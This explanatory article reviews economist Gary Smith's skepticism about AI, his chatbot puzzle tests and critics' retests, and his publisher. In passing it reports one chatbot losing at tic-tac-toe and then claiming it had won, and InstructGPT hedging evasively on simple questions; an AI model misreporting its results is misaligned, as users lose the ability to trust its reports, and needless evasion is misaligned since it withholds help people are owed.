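# Criticisms of Gary Smith's AI skepticism and how his claims have fared

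## What has Gary Smith argued about AI?

Gary Smith, an economist and emeritus professor at Pomona College, has argued since 2018 that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not understand what they process and that people should not trust them with important decisions. He often supports this by asking chatbots simple questions and publishing their wrong answers. Critics reply that newer models soon pass his tests and that he misunderstands how the systems work. Most of his AI articles appear in Mind Matters, the online magazine of the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, and some critics object to this because the institute is known for promoting intelligent design.

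Smith wrote about bad statistics before he wrote about AI. In *Generative AI*, a Pomona College interview from the early days of chatbots, he traced his interest to fifty years of teaching investing, a field full of people who find patterns in stock prices that turn out to be accidents. One such pattern tied the market to snow in Boston on Christmas Eve, and another to which conference won the Super Bowl. Searching data for patterns without starting from a hypothesis is called data mining, and Smith described AI as "data mining on steroids." *The AI Delusion* (2018) was the first of his four Oxford University Press books on the theme. He wrote the next two, *The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science* (2019) and *The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020), with Jay Cordes. In the last, *Distrust* (2023), he blames the falling credibility of science on disinformation, data mining and "data torturing", which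 means trying one analysis after another until the wanted result appears.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Since 2022 Smith has mainly criticized large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every word that might come next. The software picks a word, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

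The software usually picks the next word at random, according to the model's probabilities. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. For example, a model might give "down" a probability of 60% after "the apple fell", "from" 30% and "off" 10%. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the three words get about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they get about 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero the software always picks the most likely word, so the model nearly always repeats its answer. Chatbots normally run above zero, so the same question can get different answers in different chats. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, explains this randomness to fellow economists by comparing LLMs with autoregressive models, which forecast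 the next value of a series from the values before it.

After training an LLM to predict text, developers usually train it further. In fine-tuning on human feedback, people write good answers or rank the model's own, and training on this feedback makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. This changes the model itself rather than attaching a stored reply to a single question. A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Smith rejects the label, and his Mind Matters author page lists an article titled "No, Large Reasoning Models Do Not Reason".

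### The argument from lack of understanding

Smith has made much the same argument about every kind of AI he has discussed:

1. AI programs find statistical patterns in data.
2. They do not know what the data refer to in the real world.
3. So they cannot tell a meaningful pattern from a coincidence.
4. So people should not trust predictions or advice that rest on those patterns alone.

In 2019, before ChatGPT, Smith wrote an essay for Oxford University Press' blog called *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*. For it, he invented 1,000 people, half of whom had suffered heart attacks, and used a random number generator to make up their spending in 100 categories. By chance, the people without heart attacks "spent" more on small appliances and household paper products. Anyone who knows what a paper towel is would reject the idea that it prevents heart attacks. A program doesn't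 have that knowledge, and if its workings are hidden, people can't catch the mistake either.

The result is unsurprising, because an analyst who accepts any difference that chance would produce only one time in twenty will make about five false discoveries among 100 meaningless categories. Smith's *Data Mining Fool's Gold* (2020) argues that as data sets grow, possible patterns multiply much faster than useful ones, so a growing share of what data mining finds is worthless. A hundred variables make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500.

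In his City Journal review of *The AI Delusion*, the philosopher Edward Feser picked out the example of a program that can search a story for the word "betrayal" but lacks the concept. It will miss a story of betrayal that never uses the word and flag a story that only mentions the word in passing.

The weakest step in Smith's argument is the inference that a program that doesn't know what data mean can't spot a coincidence. In the Mind Matters article *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (2026), he described researchers who based a trading strategy on Google searches for the word "debt". Over the seven years of data they studied, it returned 23.0% a year, against 2.2% for buying and holding stocks. Over the next seven years it returned 2.81%, against 8.60%. The new data exposed the coincidence, and a program can run that check without knowing what debt is. Smith could partly answer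 that some flukes pass the check. Of 499,500 meaningless pairs, about 25,000 would pass a one-in-twenty test, and about 1,250 of those would pass again on new data. But each further round removes most of what is left. Knowing what the data mean is a quick and easy way to filter out coincidences, but repeated tests on new data can filter them out too.

### From data mining to chatbots

Smith turned to chatbots in early 2022, when he began publishing the odd answers he got from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. He applied his existing argument about data mining to them. In the 2026 Mind Matters article, he wrote that LLMs are data miners that look for patterns in words instead of numbers, and that they cannot know whether a statement is true because they do not know how words relate to the world. The typical error he described changed from coincidences mistaken for causes, in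 *The AI Delusion*, to false statements written in fluent prose.

The comparison between market data and human writing is loose. Most correlations in a big table of market data are accidental, but most regularities in human writing exist because people were describing something, so a program that predicts their sentences well will also reproduce a good deal of truth. Smith partly concedes this. In *ChatGPT and its ilk are still "fake" intelligence* (Salon, 2023), he called chatbots' responses "generally correct". He objects that the model has no means of checking them.

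Smith argues that bigger models trained on more text will still not know what words mean, and that human trainers cannot anticipate every question. His favorite examples come from personal finance. In the Mind Matters article *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water* (2025), he asked two chatbots whether it was better to borrow $1,200 for a refrigerator over one year at 12% interest or over twenty years at 1%. Both added up the payments, found that the twenty-year loan cost more in total, and favored the one-year loan, though GPT-5 noted that the longer loan was easier on monthly cash flow. Smith objected that they had ignored the time value of money, the principle that a dollar due in twenty years is less of a burden than a dollar due now. If the borrower could earn 5% elsewhere, the payments on the 1% loan would be worth about $836 today and those on the 12% loan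 about $1,245. Smith concluded that trainers could steer a model to the right answer for one loan, but that the model would not be able to apply the principle to another.

Smith worries about the trust people place in such systems. Since at least 2019 he has argued, in nearly the same words each time, that the real danger is "that we think computers are smarter than us" and so let them make decisions they should not make, in areas such as hiring, lending, insurance and prison sentencing. In Salon's *An AI that can "write" is feeding delusions* (2023), he attributed this misplaced trust to the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by turning users' statements back into questions. Users confided in it even though they knew it was a program. Smith dismisses the opposite fear, that AI will become too capable. When thousands of people in technology signed warnings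 about advanced AI in the spring of 2023, he replied in the Mind Matters article *The LLM Deep Fake* (2023) that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm unreliable algorithms were already doing, and that it suited companies with products to sell.

Smith accepts that LLMs have uses, but one of his arguments seems to leave them very few. In the Mind Matters article *Large Language Models Are Often Wrong, Never in Doubt* (2024), he argued that people who know the answer don't need to ask, and people who don't know it can't trust the reply. This overlooks answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Smith and the technology writer Jeffrey Funk gave an example that same month in another Mind Matters article, *Universities Should Prioritize Critical Thinking Over Large Language Models* (2024). They recommended LLMs for finding a name the user can't quite recall, because the user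 will recognize it at once.

### Four kinds of claim

Smith tends not to distinguish between several claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that a particular model failed a particular question. In the Mind Matters article *Illusions* (November 2025), he asked GPT-5 to explain a joke by the comedian Will Rogers, that the "Okies" who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. The joke works if the migrants were below Oklahoma's average and above California's. For example, if Oklahomans score 5, 7 and 9 and Californians score 1 and 3, moving the 5 raises Oklahoma's average from 7 to 8 and California's from 2 to 3. GPT-5 got it wrong in five of six chats. In one answer, the newcomers were less intelligent than the Californians but still raised California's average, which is impossible.

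That report is about GPT-5 in November 2025, so a later model's success would show only that the failure has not lasted, not that the report was wrong. Six tries also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 36% to nearly 100%.

In April 2024, Smith and Funk predicted that even with more training text and more human correction, LLMs "will continue to lack the critical thinking skills" needed to judge a new idea. As evidence, they described a study of five Boston neighborhoods that found higher test scores where children had access to more library books. Asked for a report with recommendations, three chatbots failed to notice that differences between the neighborhoods' families might explain the scores. A later model could refute the prediction, provided people agree on what counts as critical thinking and the test is new. If the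 question or its answer is in the training data or the search results, a problem known as contamination, a correct reply is weak evidence. In his 2023 article on the "deep fake", Smith suggested avoiding this problem by changing the details of a familiar puzzle, such as the colors or number of the cards.

Smith has also criticized the reliability of LLMs, meaning how often they are right in ordinary use and whether they signal when they may be wrong. In January 2026 he called them "inherently unreliable", which implies that all future LLMs will be unreliable too. His examples included an Air Canada chatbot that misstated the airline's bereavement fares and a court filing that cited nonexistent cases. Such examples show that errors happen and that some are harmful, but not how common they are. One correct answer from a new model would not settle the question, but a low error rate across the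 tasks people use it for would be strong evidence against his claim. Smith does not specify how low that rate would have to be.

Smith's boldest claim is that LLMs understand nothing, and his February 2023 Mind Matters article, *Let's Take the "I" Out of AI*, shows why it is hard to test. He gave ChatGPT the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant may switch. ChatGPT correctly answered that switching wins two times in three, which Smith attributed to the training text or to human fine-tuning. He then raised the number of doors to ten. If the host opens one door, switching to one of the other eight wins 11.25% of the time, against 10% for staying. ChatGPT said switching wins 12.5% of the time and called this lower than 10%, and Smith took the answer as proof that it did not understand the problem. He added that fine-tuners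 might have fixed the answers by the time anyone read the article, but that this would not change "the inescapable fact" that LLMs do not grasp meaning. Smith thus counts wrong answers as support for his claim but does not count right answers against it. This is awkward for him because his *Data Mining Fool's Gold* opens by defining the scientific method as the rigorous testing of falsifiable conjectures.

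In Salon in April 2023, Smith wrote that an LLM would have to pass Winograd schema challenges to count as real artificial intelligence. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too small," where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. He presented passing as a requirement, but he never wrote that a model that passed would understand language.

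Smith's claim could be true even if it can't be tested. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates what intelligence is from how anyone could detect it, and Smith's claim may concern the first. Researchers have not settled what understanding is either. In Harvard University's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa said there was "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand, while the philosopher Cheryl Chen held that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way ChatGPT is not. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that LLMs appear to have some understanding of language.

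In the February 2023 article, Smith called the debate over definitions a distraction. He wrote that the question that mattered was whether computers are competent enough for people to trust them with specific tasks. By that standard, his forecasts and his claims about reliability matter most, and he derives both from the models' lack of understanding. If a model that understands nothing in his sense can still reason through new problems and give dependable advice, his inference fails, whether or not he is right about understanding.

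## Did newer models make his chatbot tests out of date?

Newer models have made Smith's chatbot tests largely out of date. They gave good answers to most of the questions discussed here, sometimes within days. But some widely used chatbots still failed one of the puzzles a year after Smith published it, and his critics' retests were often as informal as his own tests.

### GPT-3 and the forty contractors

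In January 2022 Smith published some odd answers from GPT-3. He had asked it four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was no, and the other was that it depended, followed by a question about whether he had a TV. He also asked eight times why the number of times Donald Trump tweeted the word "great" was correlated with the high temperature in Pyongyang three days later. According to one reply, the tweets brought business to North Korea. Another mentioned the prices of corn and krill.

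When Smith tried again on March 18, GPT-3 advised against the stairs both times and answered every time that there was no known reason for the Pyongyang correlation. In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022), he attributed the change to human workers. He had read that about 40 contractors labeled data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human feedback. He concluded that "OpenAI evidently employs 40 humans to clean up GPT-3's answers manually."

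Some answers changed overnight, which seemed to confirm this. On March 18, Smith asked GPT-3 whether he should grade his students with random numbers and whether he should start a campfire with a match or a bat. Both responses were that there was no definitive answer. On March 19, the answers were no to the random numbers and a match for the campfire. Smith compared GPT-3 to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a chess master hidden inside.

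The statistician Andrew Gelman repeated the claim on his blog, under a title about OpenAI "hiring an army of humans." Several readers replied that Smith had misunderstood what the contractors did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. The contractors wrote good answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts used in the first stage of training. For a second set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked the model's answers, four to nine at a time. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings. It then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly, and nobody edits GPT-3's replies to users afterwards.

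Other readers thought random sampling had misled Smith by giving him a bad answer one day and a good one the next. One asked the campfire question several times and got a range of answers, including that either a match or a bat would do.

Sampling explains Smith's January results better than his March ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. Four tries will all be right 13% of the time (0.6⁴) and all wrong 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴), so they will give a mixture about 84% of the time. The contradictory answers Smith got about the stairs are therefore to be expected from such a model. In March, however, he reported that some questions got one answer "over and over" on the 18th and a different one over and over on the 19th. He didn't say how many times he had asked, but if he had asked five times a day, the same model would give five wrong answers followed by five right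 ones less than once in a thousand times. A low temperature setting would explain why the answers repeated within a day, but not why they changed overnight.

A change of model would explain both. A reader reported that, at temperature zero, Smith's earlier answers matched those of text-davinci-001, which hedged more, and his later answers matched those of the newer text-davinci-002. OpenAI had announced the newer version on March 15, three days before Smith's retest. His January tests probably ran on a third model, because OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), dated January 27, announced InstructGPT as the new default.

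It is unclear how Smith came to switch. He also reported a third repeated answer on March 28, again evasive, so he may have changed models or settings more than once. That would fit another exchange on the blog, in which Smith asked three times whether tying his shoelaces together would help him jump higher and got the same evasive answer each time. Gelman asked the same question and mostly got versions of "no."

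The evasive answers have an explanation too. Smith thought GPT-3 was stalling on hard questions and alerting the labelers to fix them by the next day. But Ouyang and colleagues had reported that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspected their instructions were partly to blame, because they had told their labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters.

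Katyanna Quach, a reporter at The Register, asked OpenAI about Smith's claim. A spokesperson told her that "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers." Smith then wrote on Gelman's blog, "I was mistaken," though he was still puzzled by the overnight change. Gelman retitled his post and added a note calling it misleading. A copy of Smith's own article stored in February 2026 has no correction.

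In April 2022, Mind Matters' *Soylent AI is…people!* repeated the mistake and took Smith's suspicion further. Its author asked GPT-3 whether humans were answering his questions and believed its reply that they were. An LLM's description of its own workings is only more predicted text, and GPT-3 also generated a reply saying that the model was not human.

Smith had a point about human help. OpenAI told people who used InstructGPT on its test page that it might train later models on what they typed, so failures could be used as training material. Some of the improvements also looked narrow. One reader asked many times, at the highest temperature setting, whether sour milk improves grape juice, and always got the same sensible "no" as Smith. When he asked about wine and sour cream instead, he got a hedged answer.

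But a store of handwritten replies can't explain everything Ouyang and colleagues found. InstructGPT also got better at following instructions in languages other than English and answering questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either.

### Rotated tic-tac-toe and relabeled chess

In June 2023 Smith wrote in Mind Matters that LLMs were "far more impressive now" than a few months or a year before. A year earlier, he had asked GPT-3 about studying after a test to get a better score, and GPT-3's answer was that it "couldn't hurt to try." ChatGPT's answer was now that it would be too late for that test.

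He still expected the models to fail at novel questions, and he gave an example. A box holds three cards: one red on both sides, one blue on both sides, and one red on one side and green on the other. If you draw a card at random and see a red side, the chance that the other side is green is 1/3, because only one of the three red sides has green behind it. The usual version of the puzzle has no green. ChatGPT gave him three different wrong answers (1, 2/3 and 1/2).

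In January 2025 Smith tried new puzzles on o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. His best-known one appears in *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent* (Mind Matters, 2025). He told o1 about a "new version" of tic-tac-toe in which the 3×3 grid is rotated 90 degrees to the right, and asked whether rotating the grid right or left would be better and which would be harder for expert players.

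The rotation changes nothing. Number the squares 1 to 9, from left to right and top to bottom. A quarter turn to the right moves the corners from 1 to 3, 3 to 9, 9 to 7 and 7 to 1. It moves the middle squares of the sides from 2 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 4 and 4 to 2, and leaves 5 where it is. The eight winning lines then move as follows:

| Winning line | After the turn |
|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 3-6-9 |
| 4-5-6 | 2-5-8 |
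| 7-8-9 | 1-4-7 |
| 1-4-7 | 1-2-3 |
| 2-5-8 | 4-5-6 |
| 3-6-9 | 7-8-9 |
| 1-5-9 | 3-5-7 |
| 3-5-7 | 1-5-9 |

Both columns contain the same eight lines, so every strategy still works. An empty board even looks the same after the turn.

At first o1 wrote that the gameplay "might remain the same," but it then wrote that a left rotation would be harder for experts. Smith put the same questions to three other chatbots, and Gelman published the answers in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025). Gemini Flash answered that the rotation would "significantly alter the strategy," and DeepSeek that a left rotation would upset the experts' muscle memory.

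Smith repeated the test on GPT-5 that August, in Mind Matters' *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out "Rotated" Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…* (2025). This time the model correctly stated that the rotation leaves the set of possible wins unchanged, but it wrongly claimed that the rotation would make the game harder for humans. When Smith asked it to rank three rotations by how confusing they were, it put 90 degrees right first, 90 degrees left second and 180 degrees last.

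The chess puzzle came from Abhijit Mahabal, an engineer at Pinterest, and Smith published it alongside his first tic-tac-toe test. Mahabal proposed a game in which knights and bishops trade both starting squares and moves. The piece next to the rook is now called a bishop but moves like a knight, so only the names and shapes have changed. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested also carving the knights to look like bishops and vice versa, so that the board looks and plays exactly like ordinary chess. After 28 seconds of "thinking," o1 wrote 1,406 words of advice that included looking for "brand-new tactics."

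### What readers found when they tried again

Readers of Gelman's blog ran both puzzles on other models, beginning soon after he posted Smith's first results.

| Date | Model | Puzzle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tic-tac-toe | Called the game identical throughout |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | Tic-tac-toe | Saw the symmetry for one reader, argued with another |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 with reasoning | Tic-tac-toe | Saw the symmetry, but made practical mistakes |
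| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Tic-tac-toe | "Exactly the same game" |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tic-tac-toe | Saw through it and made jokes about it |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Chess | Right at once |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3, fast version | Chess | Wrong |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3, reasoning version | Chess | Corrected the mistake |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Tic-tac-toe | Right after a clarification |
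| January 2026 | DeepSeek | Chess | Wrong |

Gemini 3 Pro's first answer was that rotating the board once before the game changes nothing, but rotating it after every move makes the complexity explode. The second claim is wrong if the marks rotate with the board, because three marks in a row stay in a row. When the reader specified that the board was rotated only once, before the game, the model gave the right answer and the right reason.

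These are anecdotes, most come from a single conversation, and the prompts differed. The reader who tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked Smith's questions in order. The reader who tested Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro described the whole "invention" in one message, which made it easier to see that nothing was new. He didn't report asking which rotation would confuse people more, the kind of question GPT-5 got wrong. Another reader found in August 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost at ordinary tic-tac-toe and then claimed it had won.

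Gelman also judged the chatbot answers more strictly than some of his readers did. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the choice between left and right "purely aesthetic," he objected that there was no aesthetic difference either, since the empty board looks the same both ways. The objection is fair, but this mistake is much smaller than advising experts to prepare for a harder game.

### Retroactively validated hype

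Gelman has often published Smith's examples with approval, but he noticed that they go out of date. In *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), he described a pattern in which a company claims its AI can do something it can't, and a year later the AI can do it, or something like it. He contrasted this with the blood-testing company Theranos and the hyperloop, which never worked as advertised.

The pattern weakens Smith's forecasts more than his warnings. People who believed the company in the first year still got bad answers, and Smith was right to say so. But he was wrong to treat the failures as permanent.

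Gelman added that developers who see such a failure try to program something more general than a patch for one question. Some of his readers doubted this. One argued that writing better answers, ranking outputs and adding hidden instructions are all patches. Another replied that retraining a model on one kind of question also shifts its answers to other kinds, often unpredictably. The way to find out whether a developer has made a general fix or a patch is to try new variations on the question, which few of the readers did.

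In January 2026, one reader pointed out that everyone in the discussion had found the chess puzzle on the internet, and so could the chatbots. This possible contamination makes the later successes weaker evidence, but it can't explain all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, before Smith published his tic-tac-toe puzzle, so it can't have learned the answer from him in training. Gemini 3's fast version failed at chess even though the solution had been online for a year.

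Contamination can also produce wrong answers. In January 2025 Smith gave o1 a Monty Hall problem with only two doors. The host shows a goat behind the door the contestant didn't pick, so the car must be behind the contestant's door and switching always loses. o1 repeated the answer to the three-door problem, that switching wins two times in three.

Smith's defenders can also say that some of the successes took extra prompting. The reader who argued with o3-mini had to ask it for a line that wins in one game and loses in the other before it changed its answer and called the games "essentially identical." A user who didn't already know the answer would not have known to ask for that. Opus 4.1, however, identified the game in its first reply to one reader.

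Smith also steered the chatbot, but in the opposite direction. He presented the game as new and then asked which rotation was harder, which implies that one of them is. A reader complained that such tests are meaningless because developers train chatbots to be helpful, so they answer trick questions as if the premise were true. Gelman replied that this was the point. His argument is stronger if the question is how far to trust a chatbot, since people often ask questions that rest on a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues had seen the same weakness in 2022, when InstructGPT produced theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. But a leading question is a poor way to measure what a model can do at its best with suitable settings.

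The choice of model matters for the same reason. One reader suspected that Smith had tested the weaker version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT gave people by default, while the version with reasoning did better. If so, Smith's result was weak evidence of the technology's limits in August 2025, but it did show what many ordinary users would have seen. Five months later, Gemini 3's default fast version failed at relabeled chess, while another version got it right. A user who didn't know the answer would have had no particular reason to switch.

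## Do his publisher and his resemblance to Gary Marcus weaken his case?

Smith's publisher is a reason to check his examples carefully, but it doesn't refute his argument, which has no religious premise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and better-known critic of LLMs, has reached similar conclusions in a different way. That gives Smith some support, but many of Marcus's examples are also out of date.

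### The Walter Bradley Center

The Discovery Institute, a nonprofit think tank in Seattle, is best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than undirected evolution does. In July 2018 it launched the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which publishes Mind Matters. Robert Marks, the center's director and an electrical engineer at Baylor University, told AI and Faith that he started the center with Bill Dembski, who paid for the startup. *Bob Marks on Why AI Won't Destroy the World, or Save It*, an episode of the institute's intelligent design podcast, ID the Future, introduces Marks as the author of technical papers that use information to make a case for design.

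The Walter Bradley Center took a position on AI from the beginning. Its *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI* (2018) defines human exceptionalism as the view that humans have a unique status in creation, and bases it on the belief that, of all physical beings, God made only humans in his image. It puts the center "firmly on the side of humans being exceptional and forever remaining exceptional." It lists creativity, understanding, natural language and consciousness as examples of what computers will apparently never manage.

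One of the center's arguments starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The center suggests that human creativity is likewise beyond computation. But the proof doesn't show that people can solve this problem, so it doesn't show that they can do more than machines.

Smith is a senior fellow of the center, and a request for donations below his articles mentions "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism." But he didn't get his opinions from the center. In ID the Future's *The Evaporating Promise of AGI* (2026), Marks recalled that *The AI Delusion* impressed him and that he visited Smith in California, after which they began working together on Mind Matters.

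### What critics have said about the publisher

In 2022 a reader of Gelman's blog pointed out, without further comment, that a creationist think tank hosted the Smith article under discussion. Gelman had already raised this in a postscript to an earlier post, where he said he liked Smith's writing but was "not so thrilled with everything on the site." One column he disliked said that Darwinists were "crying like little girls." Another argued that brain cells trained in a dish to play the video game Pong must be conscious if a brain has to be conscious to learn. Gelman answered that simple statistical models learn too, and that Smith keeps arguing against this kind of inference. He still defended Smith's choice to write there, noting that he writes for Slate without agreeing with everything in it and that there are worse places to publish than "sites that push creationism."

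The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit has criticized the center's people at greater length. In 2014 he asked Marks for the calculation behind a claim that a picture of Mount Rushmore contains more information than a picture of Mount Fuji, and he was still asking seven years later. In 2020 he criticized Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon and Mind Matters writer who believes that abstract thought is immaterial and can't come from the brain. Egnor had also written that computation has no meaning in itself, and Shallit asked how short-term weather forecasts could be so accurate if the computations behind them meant nothing. Mind Matters (2020) called this "clueless" and replied that people collect the measurements, write the programs and interpret the results. Smith could have made the same argument, which doesn't depend on Egnor's beliefs about the soul.

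Shallit (2023) attacked Smith by name in *Yet Another Crappy Analysis of AI* but never mentioned the institute. He was responding to an article that apparently appeared in Salon. Smith had asked ChatGPT how many pennies would be in each group if he started with 47, threw away 44 and divided the rest into equal groups. ChatGPT got it wrong, and Smith argued that it had no idea what words mean. Shallit objected that the mistake showed poor problem-solving, not ignorance of the word "pennies," and that Smith had given no testable definition of knowing what a word means. When Shallit tried the question with three groups, ChatGPT correctly put one penny in each.

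Shallit's test was not very demanding. He asked ChatGPT what a cow is and got a good definition, but a model could pick that up from its training text, as Smith would surely say. Shallit's objection about definitions is harder to answer. In *Another Bad Critique of AI, in the New York Times* (2026), he mocked another writer for telling a couple of stories about AI's mistakes without comparing its error rate with people's, a comparison that Smith's articles often omit too.

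A scientist who applied machine learning to biology, chemistry and medicine also responded to the center's launch in *The Discovery Institute's Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on the Peaceful Science forum. He hoped that the institute would find "a more constructive voice" after 25 years of opposing evolution, but worried that he would now have to deal with the institute in his own field.

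None of these critics shows that the institute changed anything Smith wrote.

### Does the venue affect what readers see?

Smith and Marks agree about AI's limits but give different reasons. In the 2025 Mind Matters podcast *The Hype and Limitations of Generative AI*, Marks said that computers would never have "flashes of genius." Smith agreed but quickly moved on to everyday predictions about stock prices, car accidents and job performance. He said LLMs "as currently structured" can't make these reliably because they don't know what words mean. An atheist could accept all of that, and Smith's wording leaves room for a different kind of machine, while the center's 2018 paper rules out future computers as well as present ones.

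Smith has also made his case in his Oxford University Press books and in outlets such as Salon and MarketWatch. If Shallit was criticizing a Salon article, the weaknesses he found can't be blamed on Mind Matters.

The venue matters more for Smith's examples than for his arguments, because readers can judge an argument for themselves but can't see the chats that an author or editor left out. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly. Someone who asks it 1,000 questions will get about 50 wrong answers. A magazine could publish only those, report each one accurately, and still give its readers a very poor idea of how often chatbots fail.

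Some evidence suggests that the center selects for skepticism. Marks sought Smith out because of a book that already argued for AI's limits. The conclusion is also useful to the institute. The show notes for the podcast episode *The Evaporating Promise of AGI* describe the things that make humans unique as "central to the theory of intelligent design," and two months later the same podcast ran *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026). The earlier episode was a rerun. The institute broadcast it in June 2026, but Smith's references to recent events date the interview to late 2024. The show notes don't mention this gap of about eighteen months, which is a long time in AI.

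But Marks did push back in that interview. When Smith brought up a court filing with invented cases, Marks asked whether developers could fix such problems. Smith said he didn't think so.

The evidence that the center is slow to correct errors is weaker. Mind Matters left Smith's mistaken 2022 claim about human editors uncorrected, while Gelman corrected his own post. In the 2025 podcast, Smith said he had asked OpenAI's o1 how a man and a goat could cross a river in a boat, but the long, silly answer he read out was mostly about a girl and a pig. He had probably mixed up two versions of the puzzle, and Marks didn't ask about the mismatch. People make slips like this in conversation, and many magazines leave old errors in place, so neither case shows that the center's beliefs were to blame.

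### The tests by Davis and Marcus

Explicit comparisons of Smith with Marcus are few and slight. Mind Matters' *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering "phony comfort"* (2024) likened Marcus's view to one Smith and Funk had published there the day before. On Gelman's blog, a reader joked that people named Gary tend to be skeptical of LLMs. Gelman replied that these were "baby boomer curmudgeons," since the name's popularity had peaked in the 1940s and 1950s.

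Like Smith, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis publish questions that language models get wrong, and Smith has borrowed some of them. In August 2020, Marcus and Davis reported in MIT Technology Review on how well GPT-3 continued stories they had begun. In one, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw. In another, someone had stirred lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 wrote that this was a bad idea because the cigarette kept falling on the floor, and then that "he" decided to start the Cremation Association of North America.

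Smith tried both prompts again in March 2022. GPT-3 now suggested serving dinner in the dining room and wrote that the cigarette made the lemonade taste even worse. He accepted these as good answers, though the first avoids the problem of moving the table.

The blogger Scott Alexander ran a larger retest in *My Bet* (2022). He argued that critics, "usually Gary Marcus," find trivial tasks that an AI fails, conclude that the tasks need true intelligence, and move on to slightly harder tasks when a bigger model succeeds. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded. He also tried a similar question each time to make sure that OpenAI hadn't added the answer by hand. Of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version got four right and another half right.

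Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running their whole set of examples again:

| Test | Prompts | Right | Wrong | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Marcus, 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| Davis and Marcus, June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

The 2020 total is higher because they ran almost every example at two settings. They found the newer answers less bizarre but only slightly more often correct, and with so few prompts the five-point gain could easily be chance. Some answers had become worse. One prompt described six frogs on a log, then had two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

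Their grading was strict. When a diner had no spoon for a bowl of soup, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for one, or for a fork or straw if there were no spoons. They marked the answer as a failure because it included a fork.

Davis and Marcus also objected that Alexander had chosen only prompts that GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Suppose a model gets each question right half the time. If you ask it 80 questions and then repeat the 40 or so that it failed, it will get about 20 of those right, which looks like progress even though the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Smith has written about it in a paper on football betting, listed in Pomona College's *Gary N. Smith*, but in March 2022 he also went back to the questions GPT-3 had "flubbed."

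So the June rerun was better evidence of how much GPT-3 had improved than Alexander's six prompts. But Alexander was mainly predicting that bigger models would soon fix most such mistakes, and later models' success with Smith's own puzzles fits that prediction. Alexander allowed that Marcus might still be right that GPT models lack some kind of intelligence, but he argued that these failures couldn't show it because they kept disappearing.

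### Marcus's reply

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change." He thought the systems still lacked cognitive models of the world, meaning internal representations of things, people and causes. He thought the individual prompts mattered less than the kinds of mistake they revealed. He also complained that OpenAI had promised him and Davis access to GPT-3 in 2020 and never provided it, so they had relied on a stranger's help for their first 150 or so tests.

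He gave a new example from Davis. People had just discovered that GPT-3 did better on some problems if they added "Let's think step by step." Davis tried this with a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3's steps were that someone must bury the cow and that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and its answer was nine months.

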